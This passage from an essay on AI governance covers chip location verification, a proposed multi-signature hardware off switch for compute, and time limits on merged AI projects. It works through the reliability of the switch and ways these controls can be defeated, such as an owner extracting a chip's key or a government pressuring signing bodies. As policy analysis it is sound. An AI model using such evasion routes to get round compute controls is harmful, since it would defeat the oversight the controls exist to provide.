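Recall would be more practical if a chip's location could be verified. A trusted server sends the chip a coded challenge, and the chip uses a secret key to answer. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. But an owner who extracted the key could answer from a different machine. A chip's location also doesn't reveal what it is running, and inspectors would need legal authority in the country where they found the chip. Kryś and colleagues describe work on chip-based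 monitoring as preliminary.

Buterin's proposed off switch would go further, because the hardware would stop unless three international bodies kept signing their approval. Its reliability depends heavily on how many signatures are required. Suppose each body independently has a 90% chance of refusing when it should and a 10% chance of refusing when it shouldn't. If the chips need all three signatures, any one body can stop them, so they would stop in 99.9% of genuine emergencies but also in 27% of false alarms. If any two signatures were enough, the chips would stop in 97% of genuine emergencies and only 3% of false alarms.

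Requiring two of three signatures looks much better on these numbers, but the bodies might not be independent. If one government could pressure two of them, it could threaten to shut down everyone's compute. The switch also wouldn't work on chips sold before it existed. Those chips would soon be a small part of the world's stock, but enough of them in one place could still train a dangerous model.

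A government could also set time limits on concentration, for example by requiring a merged AI project to dissolve after five years. The Roman Republic did something similar by appointing emergency dictators for up to six months. For about three centuries, they generally gave up power on time. Then Sulla, backed by an army loyal to him, took the office with no fixed term, and Julius Caesar later had himself made dictator for life. A merged project would be safest to create while soldiers, officials and rival developers could still force it to dissolve.
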